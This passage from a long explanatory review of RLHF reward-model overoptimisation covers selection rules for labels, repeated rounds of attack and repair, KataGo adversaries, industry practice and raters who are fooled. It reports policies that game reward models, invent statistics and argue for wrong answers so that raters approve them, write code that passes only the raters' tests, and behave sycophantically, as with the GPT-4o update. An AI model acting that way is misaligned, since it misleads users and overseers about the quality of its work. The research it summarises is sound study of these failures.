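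In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and another from the reference policy, and obtains a label. It then refits the reward model to all the labels so far and computes the new optimal policy. Wu and colleagues measure regret, the total amount by which successive policies fall short of the best possible value of the KL-penalised objective. Regret grows only in proportion to log T, where T is the number of labels, which matches the best earlier result for optimistic methods under the Bradley–Terry model.

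However, the guarantee includes a factor of exp(η), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. At that setting, an underrated answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time could appear only once in 2.2 million responses from the current policy. Raters would still see it in about 1% of comparisons on that prompt, because the other response in each pair comes from the reference policy. Developers who use exploit search could get some of the same protection by pairing exploits with randomly drawn responses from the starting model.

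The theorem assumes that the correct reward function is among the candidates and that the algorithm finds the exact optimum each time. Wu and colleagues tested it in small simulations with six actions and η set to 1, where greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimism. The theorem does not apply to a search that drops the KL penalty to reach more distant exploits, because the ratio then has no upper bound.

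### Efficient exploration with language models

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of selection rules for language models, included a rule that favoured high scores. The small model Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, a selection rule chose two, and a simulated rater labelled the pair. The experiment then used the finished reward model to choose the best of 100 responses, without training the language model itself, and measured how often the chosen response beat an ordinary one.

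The rule that favoured high scores was the best of those that ignored uncertainty, but double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer labels. It picks a reward model at random from the ensemble and takes the response that model scores highest, then repeats the draw until it gets a second, different response. It also did better than choosing the pair with the greatest choice variance, which Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest can waste labels on responses that earlier labels have shown to be poor.

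Double Thompson sampling uses uncertainty but can still select an exploit that the reward models confidently score highly. All three models in the first table score the padded answer highest, so the rule would always show it to the rater, along with one of the other answers picked at random.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) then trained the language model as well. The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The simulated rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They compared four methods, using 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science.

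| Method | Source of the responses | Pair sent to the simulated rater |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Two random responses |
| Periodic | A policy retrained after every 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
| Online | The current policy, updated after every 64 labels | Two chosen at random from sixteen |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy, updated after every 64 labels | The two of sixteen with the greatest choice variance |

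To estimate the choice variance, they attached an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a label on that pair would give the reward model almost no information about the task. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral".

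Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This tenfold saving comes from both collecting labels online and selecting which pairs to label. An online method that also updated the policy continually but chose its pairs at random did much better than offline training, and adding selection improved the results further. Asghari and colleagues plot curves for both online methods but state a multiple only for the one with selection.

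They also project a 1,000-fold saving, in which a million labels would do the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants, and extended both curves. The offline curve would have to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as there were training prompts. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%, so it rules out a plateau or a late decline in advance.

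Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms "tank" after a certain number of batches, even though new labels keep arriving. Training normally raises the probability of one response in each pair and lowers that of the other, using signals of equal size. Asghari and colleagues prevented the decline by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both signals. The nudge doesn't change how the reward model ranks the responses, so at least part of the decline probably came from how the policy was trained, not from exploits that labels could have corrected.

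This selection method might have missed the most persistent exploits. The 100 small networks all take the same internal representation of the response as input, so a fault in that representation may affect all of them alike. The evaluation doesn't show whether the method missed these exploits, because it measured only the average win rate on 1,000 new prompts.

### Selection rules that do worse than random choice

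In a broader comparison, the choice-variance approach did poorly. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses to each prompt from a pool of 30 language models, selected pairs of responses using different rules, and had another language model label the pairs. They used each resulting dataset to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons without a reward model.

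The table shows the improvement over the same 8-billion-parameter starting model. Scores run from 0 to 1, and Melikidze and colleagues treat differences as significant if they are at least 0.008 for policies or 0.02 for reward models.

| Selection rule | Pair that it looks for | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | Widest range of plausible choice probabilities | 0.016 | 0.297 |
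| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One that could be the best and one that could be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

InfoMax, which is close to the choice-variance rule, produced a worse policy than random choice did and a reward model that was not significantly better. Double Thompson sampling was worse than random choice on both measures, although it had won the earlier comparison. Melikidze and colleagues found that it picked good responses, but the two responses in a pair were often so similar in quality that the policy learned little from the label.

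The last two rules in the table are their own, and both look for large gaps. With only 5,000 to 10,000 labels, these rules produced better policies than 60,000 labels chosen at random. DeltaUCB selects the pair with the largest

(average score of y + β · its standard deviation) − (average score of y′ − β · its standard deviation).

Here β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. With β at 1, DeltaUCB would choose the padded and unusual answers from the first table, whose plausible gap is 7.1. The rater would then prefer the unusual answer, contradicting the reward model. That one label would expose both the overestimate of the padded answer and the underestimate of the unusual one.

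More often, though, a response with a very low score really is bad, and the label only confirms the ranking. Such a label can still be useful in DPO because it gives the policy a clear example of what to avoid. It would be less useful for correcting a reward model's mistakes, though DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model in the table.

The results also depend on the training method. Random choice and double Thompson sampling performed much better with two alternatives to DPO, but only with large datasets. The responses came from a fixed pool of other models and the outcomes were benchmark scores, so the comparison measures average quality and doesn't test whether a policy could exploit the resulting reward models.

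### Average quality and exploits

Two selection rules can have similar average win rates even if one leaves far more exploits than the other. Suppose that 2% of a policy's responses are exploits that always lose to the baseline, and that the rest win 70% of the time. The overall win rate is 68.6%, and a selection rule that eliminated every exploit would raise it by 1.4 points, to 70%. On a test of 1,000 prompts, like the one Asghari and colleagues used, the standard error of the win rate could be as large as that gain.

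The ReQueST ablation had the same drawback because it averaged accuracy over a whole map. None of the comparisons of selection rules for language models described above counted the remaining exploits or measured how much the reward model overrated them.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer by measuring accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after training, alongside the win rate. If the win rate rises while accuracy collapses, the policy may be exploiting the judge. The researchers trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters with an online form of DPO. Their selection rule first chose the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward.

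Selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random choice, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. Ye and Benton also found no gain from selection. Oh and colleagues think the current policy's responses are informative enough that a random sample already works well. This may be why looking for large gaps helped in *ActiveUltraFeedback* but not here, since responses from 30 different models will differ in quality more than several samples from one policy. It doesn't explain the gain Asghari and colleagues found with samples from one policy, but they selected pairs by choice variance and trained a separate reward model.

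When a weak judge supplied the labels, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Active selection made the largest difference for Gemma-2B on a task about avoiding harmful answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 points with active selection, compared with 12.4 points with random selection. The standard deviation across runs was 0.8 with active selection and 14.1 with random selection, where only some runs collapsed. The difference was much smaller for the two other models tested on this task.

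The Gemma-2B result suggests that selection can make training more stable, even when it does not raise the win rate. The result is weaker evidence that selection corrects exploits, because the weak judge that labelled the pairs as the simulated rater also decided the win rate. If a policy won by exploiting a fault in that judge, further labels from the judge would have rewarded the same behaviour, whichever pairs the rule selected.

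## Do repeated rounds remove exploits or only replace them?

In the worked example, two labels removed both exploits because the reward model had only two weights and the policy had only three possible answers. A real reward model has far more faults than one round of labels can expose, and retraining can create new ones. Repeated rounds might eventually produce a reward model that the policy can't exploit. They might also keep improving the reward model, but by less each time, or enter a cycle where each repair leads to a new exploit.

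Suppose a reward model has many independent faults, which overrate different behaviours by 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and progressively fewer points. The policy always exploits the largest fault, and each round of labels removes that fault without affecting the others. The first round reduces the largest error by 6 points, but the fourth reduces it by only 0.6, so returns diminish even though every repair works. If each retraining also introduces a new 6-point error elsewhere, the largest error never falls below 6, and raters label a different exploit every round without further benefit. But if the faults share a cause, as in the worked example, one label can shrink many of them at once, and the loop may converge quickly.

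### When would the loop converge?

Let D(φ) be the distribution of prompts and responses that results when a policy trains against a reward model with weights φ. A reward model φ* is performatively stable if

φ* = the φ that minimises the average loss on D(φ*).

A reward model is stable if developers who retrain it on fresh labels for the behaviour it has produced get the same reward model back. Wolf and colleagues take this definition from research on performative prediction, which studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. A theorem from that field guarantees that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point) and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data.

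RLHF generally breaks the condition about the data. In the worked example, with the quality weight at 1, lowering the length weight from 0.17 to 0.16 hardly changes any score but switches the policy from answer C to answer A. A KL penalty softens such jumps, though a weak one has little effect. Wolf and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to 0.0001 in their experiments. At that value, if two answers have the same reference probability and one scores 0.001 points higher, the optimal policy chooses it over the other almost every time. A neural network's loss also isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the loop will converge. Even a stable reward model could underrate good answers that its policy never gives.

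### Four rounds with a simulated rater

In the four-round experiment described earlier, Wolf and colleagues trained the policy for 6,000 steps per round, long enough for it to overoptimise. They measured its true score on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

In the first round, quality collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200, and the true score became negative. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive true score even at high divergences. Pooling the labels from all rounds helped most at divergences between 50 and 200. These divergences are far larger than the 6 to 10 that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, although KL divergence also grows with response length. Developers who stop training at much lower divergences might never encounter the exploits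 that the later rounds fixed.

The growing number of labels doesn't explain all of this improvement. In one configuration, each reward model trained only on the latest round's labels, so the fourth had no more data than the first. It still avoided the collapse, probably because its labels were for responses from an optimised policy, and such responses were absent from the first model's training data. Wolf and colleagues ran this configuration with only four seeds.

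Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained in every configuration. Average scores don't show all of it. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the true scores, after rescaling both to the same average and spread. The two distributions became more similar as the policy's responses approached the kind in the training data, then less similar as the responses moved further away. This happened in all four rounds, most rapidly in the first. Each round therefore extended the range in which the reward model was reliable, but the policy could still leave that range.

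Larger reward models (160 million parameters instead of 70 million) made the alternatives to pooling and restarting more competitive. Policies that started from a weighted average of earlier weights improved substantially. By the fourth round, training against the average or lowest score from all the reward models so far did almost as well as pooling. Wolf and colleagues point out that policies overoptimise less against larger reward models, so the next round has a safer starting point.

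The experiment measured how much quality the policies lost but not how they lost it, so a slow improvement in the true score could mean either that one fault was shrinking or that smaller faults were replacing it. Baldo and colleagues examined the content of exploits after retraining and found that most were new.

### Rounds of written feedback

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested repeated rounds on larger models and harder tasks. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, to write short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment for a proposed AI alignment research project.

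Stronger models stood in for human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans. The expert model wrote a detailed critique of each piece and scored it out of 100. The reward model and the policy were copies of the same model, and the reward model also wrote an assessment before giving a score.

To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Training against the original reward model, and stopping when the expert's score began to fall, achieved 8% of that gain for stories and 39% for plans.

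In one version of their loop, the policy trains until the expert's score has clearly fallen, which they check every 50 steps with about 100 expert judgements. They then collect fresh critiques, and a strong language model turns ten of them into a new rubric for the reward model. On stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 expert judgements, roughly one fiftieth of what direct training needed. On plans, it also recovered about 35%, with one thirtieth of the judgements, but this was no better than leaving the reward model unchanged. Performance barely improved after the first update on either task. Ye and Benton suspect that once a policy has optimised against the reward model, a new prompt can do little to change the reward model's judgement.

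Fine-tuning the reward model on the expert's critiques and scores worked much better, though it needed more of them.

| Task | Expert judgements before the first round | Added in each later round | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | about 80% |
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | about 80% |
| Plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 100% |

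For stories, full recovery took about a third as many judgements as direct training, and the smallest setting recovered 80% with as few as a twentieth as many. For plans, full recovery took about a tenth as many judgements as direct training.

In these runs, the policy continued from its latest checkpoint after each update, which had failed badly for Wolf and colleagues. Timing may explain the difference, because Ye and Benton updated the reward models at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps without waiting for quality to fall. Their fine-tuned reward models were also more robust. They too found overoptimisation hard to reverse. Continuing the same policy therefore seems reasonable if developers can update the reward model before serious damage occurs. Otherwise, they should restore an earlier checkpoint.

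### Critiques and bare scores

Ye and Benton also trained a reward model to predict the expert's scores directly, without the critiques. It had as many judgements of stories as the largest setting in the table. Each update brought it back into close agreement with the expert on the current policy's stories, but in every round the policy overoptimised against it again within 200 steps. As in the cycle described at the start of the section, each repair worked for the stories the policy was already writing and failed soon after the policy changed.

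Unlike a score, a critique can explain what is wrong with a story, which may help the reward model detect the same fault elsewhere. In a further test, training on the critiques alone worked as well as training on both the critiques and the expert's scores.

However, the comparison with bare scores changed two things. The more robust reward model learned from critiques and wrote one before scoring each story, while the other produced a number immediately. Some of the difference could come from reasoning before scoring. If the richer feedback explains the difference, exploit search with ordinary labels may face the same cycle, because a choice between two answers contains even less information than a score out of 100.

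A reward model could agree with the expert on current responses and still be unsafe to optimise. In some later rounds with rubrics, the reward model's scores still correlated positively with the expert's, but training the policy on them lowered the expert's score. Ye and Benton suggest that this is partly because quality can collapse much faster than it improves, for instance when a policy starts to write incoherent or excessively long text.

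They also tested whether it mattered which stories supplied the critiques. They chose stories at random, or chose those on which the reward model's repeated scores varied most or those on which the reward model and the expert disagreed most. None of these rules produced a reward model that agreed better with the expert, either at the start or after a round of optimisation.

Choosing by disagreement resembles exploit search, except that it also picks underrated stories, so this result counts against the idea that careful selection speeds up repair. But the test was small. Each rule chose from about 100 stories, and the reward model's prompt could use only five to ten of them. Two prompts written from the same stories differed more than the selection rules' averages did. Selecting by disagreement also didn't reduce the number of labels needed, because the expert had to judge every story in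 the pool first.

All of these results come from two tasks with simulated experts, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

### Testing the reward model on a fresh policy

The Atari experiments showed that a reward model can work for the policy trained alongside it but fail when a new policy trains on it from scratch. McKinney and colleagues investigated what makes this failure more likely.

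McKinney and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, to run. They varied how long the original policy trained between batches of labels, while keeping the number of labels the same. They repeated the experiment ten times at each setting and trained five new policies on each resulting reward model. Training the original policy for longer between batches made it run better but made the new policies run worse.

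McKinney and colleagues examined the labels from one run with long training and found that nearly all the clips showed good running. With shorter training, the clips ranged from poor to good. The researchers suspect that, with long training, the reward model had too few examples of the transition from poor to good running, and so gave bad guidance to a policy that began by moving at random.

This could be a problem for exploit search, which also trains the policy hard between batches of labels. Exploit search collects plenty of behaviour that exploits the reward model, but a new policy may also need guidance on ordinary mistakes. The effect may not be general, since McKinney and colleagues found no significant sign of it in a smaller grid-world task.

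In another grid world, the policy earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original policies rarely entered the other room, so the labels hardly covered it, and some reward models mistakenly gave it high scores. With a single network as the reward model, some new policies did much better than the original, and almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original, because averaging reduced the mistaken scores.

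Ye and Benton got more encouraging results when they trained fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on the fine-tuned reward models from successive rounds. A fresh policy trained on the first reward model, which had been fine-tuned only on stories from the original policy, did not recover the full gain. Fresh policies trained on the reward models from the second and third rounds recovered it. All these reward models agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from the original policy, and the later ones proved better only after several hundred steps of training. The repairs therefore worked even for a policy that had played no part in producing the labels.

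The results may differ from those on HalfCheetah because of how the new policies started. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B begins by writing stories like those in the first batch of labels, and it probably changes during training in much the same way as the earlier copy did. A new HalfCheetah policy begins with random movement, which is very different from the good running that made up most of the labels. So a repaired reward model may be safe to reuse with a similar policy, but not with one that starts or learns very differently.

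### Nine rounds of attack and repair in Go

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, ran a similar loop for nine rounds to defend KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary, a program designed only to beat KataGo, and it won 97% of their games even though amateur players could defeat it. The adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones, known as a cyclic group, and then captured the ring before KataGo detected the threat.

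In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo on a mixture of games, 18% against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When KataGo's win rate levelled off, they trained the adversary to beat the new version. With a moderate amount of search per move, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary in each round, and the final version also beat all the earlier adversaries.

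Even so, the ninth adversary won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits per move, a measure of how much the program searches before it plays. Training this adversary took 26% as much compute as training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had never faced the intermediate versions. Trained with less than 5% of KataGo's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

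All the adversaries in the nine rounds, and the separate one, used some form of the original attack. The rings differed in size and position, or in the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one did not carry over smoothly to the next. The adversary kept finding new versions of the same fault, so the loop had neither removed the fault nor replaced it with an unrelated one.

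The reward model in RLHF corresponds to KataGo, and the policy corresponds to the adversary. Exploits should be easier to fix in Go in one respect, because the rules determine who won each game, so every label is correct and requires no human rater. In RLHF, raters provide the labels and sometimes make mistakes.

But KataGo also had to be robust to any adversary that someone might train, however strangely it played, whereas a reward model usually has to be robust only to the policy that its own developers train. That policy starts from a known model and often has a KL penalty, and the developers can stop training when quality falls. The Go results therefore do not imply that ordinary RLHF will still produce serious exploits after nine rounds.

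They do show that a system can defeat every attack it has trained on and remain vulnerable to a slight variation. To check a repaired reward model, developers should run a new search against it, since testing it on exploits that raters have already labelled may give false confidence. Such searches can take a lot of compute. In the Go experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually provide full protection, but that researchers will need ways of finding them with less compute.

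### Early practice at Anthropic and Meta

AI companies used repeated rounds for years before Wolf and colleagues studied overoptimisation in them. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described an early version in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They found that their reward models were less reliable at high scores and attributed this to a lack of labels on high-scoring responses. So they asked people to compare responses from their best policies, added these labels to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. According to the abstract, they did this about once a week. They also showed raters responses from several checkpoints and rounds at once, because RLHF tends to make a single policy's responses less varied.

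Bai and colleagues tested whether these labels were better or only more numerous. They trained two policies with the same settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. The first policy used comparisons of responses mostly from models that had not been through RLHF. The second used an equal mixture of those comparisons, comparisons of responses chosen by best-of-n sampling, and comparisons of responses from RLHF policies. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. This result with human raters supports Wolf and colleagues' finding, made with a simulated rater, that labels on optimised behaviour help more than the same number of labels on ordinary behaviour.

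The reward model's task became harder as the policies improved. After training on all the data, it predicted raters' choices correctly 74% of the time on the original comparisons, 70% on those from best-of-n sampling and 67% on those from RLHF policies. Bai and colleagues explain that good responses are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones.

Bai and colleagues collected labels on harmful behaviour by asking raters to choose the more harmful of two responses. From these labels, the reward model learned what to reject but little about what a good reply to a harmful request would look like. Early policies learned to give the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly solved this by training on more requests for ordinary help, and they planned to have raters choose the best response in future.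 A loop that labels only exploits could similarly teach a policy to fall back on bland answers.

Meta followed a similar process for *Llama 2* (2023). It collected more than a million human comparisons in weekly batches, used the latest chat models to write the responses, and trained five successive versions, each starting from the base model. Meta trained the third version only on the best responses sampled from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by including the best responses from all earlier rounds, so pooling data across rounds helped the policy as well as the reward model.

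*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new human comparisons. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used only the latest batches to train the policy with DPO. For each prompt, raters compared responses from two different models, which made it less likely that both responses would have the same fault.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a smaller, two-round test outside language modelling, with agents that built towers on request. Each round again used pooled labels and a newly trained agent.

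### Monthly labels in a recent product

Repeated updates are now normal in production, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a recent case at Meta in *CharacterFlywheel*. Between January 2024 and April 2025, they developed 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, or about one version a month. Each version started again from Llama 3.1. The human comparisons for the later versions include batches dated 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024, so new labels arrived roughly every four to six weeks.

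The table shows how often successive reward models predicted raters' choices in live conversations with the characters. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
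| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Each reward model did little better than guessing on the next month's conversations. After developers added the new labels, accuracy on that batch rose by about 12 to 14 points, and accuracy on older batches stayed about the same. The improvements therefore lasted but didn't carry over to the following month. On recorded conversations, where raters judged only the final responses, accuracy on the next batch was somewhat higher, at 56% to 62%.

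Exploits may not have caused these drops. The product gained new features during this period, and the conversations may have changed for other reasons. The results still show that a reward model can become outdated within weeks. Nie and colleagues also found in a user test that a policy trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations raised engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engage with the characters, by 10.6% compared with one trained on prompts from older versions.

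Most versions increased engagement, but the twelfth overoptimised despite the earlier rounds. On users' conversations, the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual range of 50% to 65%. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In a week-long test with users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The twelfth version also used far more emojis.

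Nie and colleagues responded by changing the instructions for raters and the mix of training data, which reduced emoji use in later versions. They also decided to keep the reward model's win rate for each new version below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The next three versions stayed within this limit, and engagement rose again. Since they changed the labels and limited optimisation at the same time, it is unclear how much each change contributed to the recovery.

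## What happens when the exploit also fools the rater?

The repairs described so far all depend on the rater rejecting the exploit. If the exploit is persuasive, the rater may mark it as the better response, and retraining will then raise its score.

The loop removes the faults that raters notice, so a growing share of those left are ones that fool them. Suppose a search finds 100 faults in the reward model. Ninety are obvious, such as a high score for repeated text, and ten are persuasive, such as a high score for invented statistics. Raters reject 95% of the obvious exploits and 30% of the persuasive ones, and each rejection removes a fault. After one round, an average of 4.5 obvious faults and 7 persuasive ones remain, which raises the persuasive share from 10% to 61%. After a second round, it is 96%.

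This count overstates how well the loop works, because approving an exploit can do more than leave it in place. In the worked example, one label on a long answer lowered the scores of all long answers. Similarly, one approval of an invented statistic can raise the scores of other answers that contain invented statistics. Raters will approve of a growing share of the policy's outputs, so developers who stop when raters are satisfied will leave these faults in the policy.

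### Random and shared mistakes

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several of them. If each of five raters is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the probability that at least three are right is

10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84%.

If each rater is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of 25 raters is right 98% of the time. But if something about the pair misleads people, so that each rater is right only 40% of the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. A majority of five is then right about 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15%.

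A reward model behaves similarly without a formal vote. If raters choose the better response 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry fit scores it ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, higher than the other. If they choose it 40% of the time, the fit scores it 0.41 lower. More labels make these estimates more precise but don't change which response scores higher.

Raters can be good on average and still fail this way. Suppose they are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 30% on the rest, which are misleading. Their overall accuracy is again 70%, but a majority of five is now right on 79% of pairs instead of 84%, and adding more raters cannot raise this above 81%. As an example of a shared mistake, Casper and colleagues say that raters who have to choose text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive answers.

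Standard checks can miss the damage that wrong labels do to a reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on human comparisons after reversing some of the labels. Reversing a random 10% lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Which labels were reversed mattered more. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. With half of all labels reversed at random, using the reward model to choose the best of up to 64 responses was no better than choosing at random, yet the model's scores kept rising with the number of candidates.

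Wu reversed labels based on how close the pairs were, not on what fools people. If raters were really fooled, the accuracy check would be even less useful, because the held-out labels would come from the same raters. A reward model that had learned their mistakes would score better than one that had not.

### Wrong answers that raters approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured this effect with people, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the policy read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the policy wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases.

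For the passages, Wen and colleagues trained policies against two reward models they had trained, one on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they simulated a hurried rater by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. Raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which.

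| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF | Rater error, before RLHF | Rater error, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly improved. In the first row, raters were right 41.5% of the time after RLHF. If that rate held for every question, a majority vote would have been less accurate than a single rater.

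The policies had learned to invent statistics, quote selectively from the passage and argue consistently for the wrong answer. The wrong programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on tests, and some wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote. One program written after RLHF passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

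The programming results also suggest that raters shared their mistakes. Two raters' judgements correlated at 0.63 with each other, but at only 0.49 with actual correctness. If the raters had erred independently, the correlation between them would have been about 0.49², or 0.24. Much of their agreement must have come from something other than correctness, probably from running similar simple tests. Developers who treat agreement between raters as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

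### The dispute over the experiment

Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF would produce such policies. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found the policy had seen only a short extract of each passage during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the extract was too short to determine the answer. The reward models hadn't seen the passage at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

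Chandna and colleagues reran the passage task with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full text. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy had stayed near 50%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains the failure to learn, but not all of the original result.

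Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text, and argue that many companies also have to cut long inputs.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their critique does not undermine the finding that raters approved more of the wrong answers from these policies, but it weakens the claim that standard RLHF leads to such policies by default. Training puts less pressure on a policy to become persuasive instead of correct when it can earn reward with correct answers, so the danger is greatest on tasks where neither the reward model nor the rater can check the answer.

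### When users like the wrong thing

Raters can also accurately report preferences that are a poor guide to what the developers want. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

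According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings differ from the labels in most RLHF experiments because a user rates a single response in their own conversation, usually without instructions or a second response for comparison, and may enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. This early assessment doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

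Optimisation can turn a small bias in raters' approval into a strong bias in the policy. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 55% of the time. The reward model learns to score the agreeable answer 0.2 points higher. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the optimal policy with a KL coefficient of 0.1 is 7.4 times as likely to give the agreeable one, which means it chooses that answer over the other 88% of the time.

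More approval data would not have exposed the sycophancy. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. If those users had been the raters in an exploit search, they would probably have approved the sycophantic responses.

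### More time and better tools

Giving raters more time should help when their mistakes come from not having read the material. The correct answers in the passage task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so unhurried readers can evidently do much better than readers with three minutes. But more time is not always enough. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

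Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit. Their raters used the full three minutes on passages both before and after RLHF. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they still made more mistakes because the outputs were harder to judge.

The programming raters also had a good tool, since they could run the code. But running it didn't expose the faults, because the policy had been rewarded for passing simple tests much like the ones the raters wrote. The benchmark's full set of tests, which averages 34 per problem, did expose them. A tool is therefore more useful if it checks something the policy hasn't already been trained to satisfy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a policy for passing every test, its correctness improved and it misled raters far less often.

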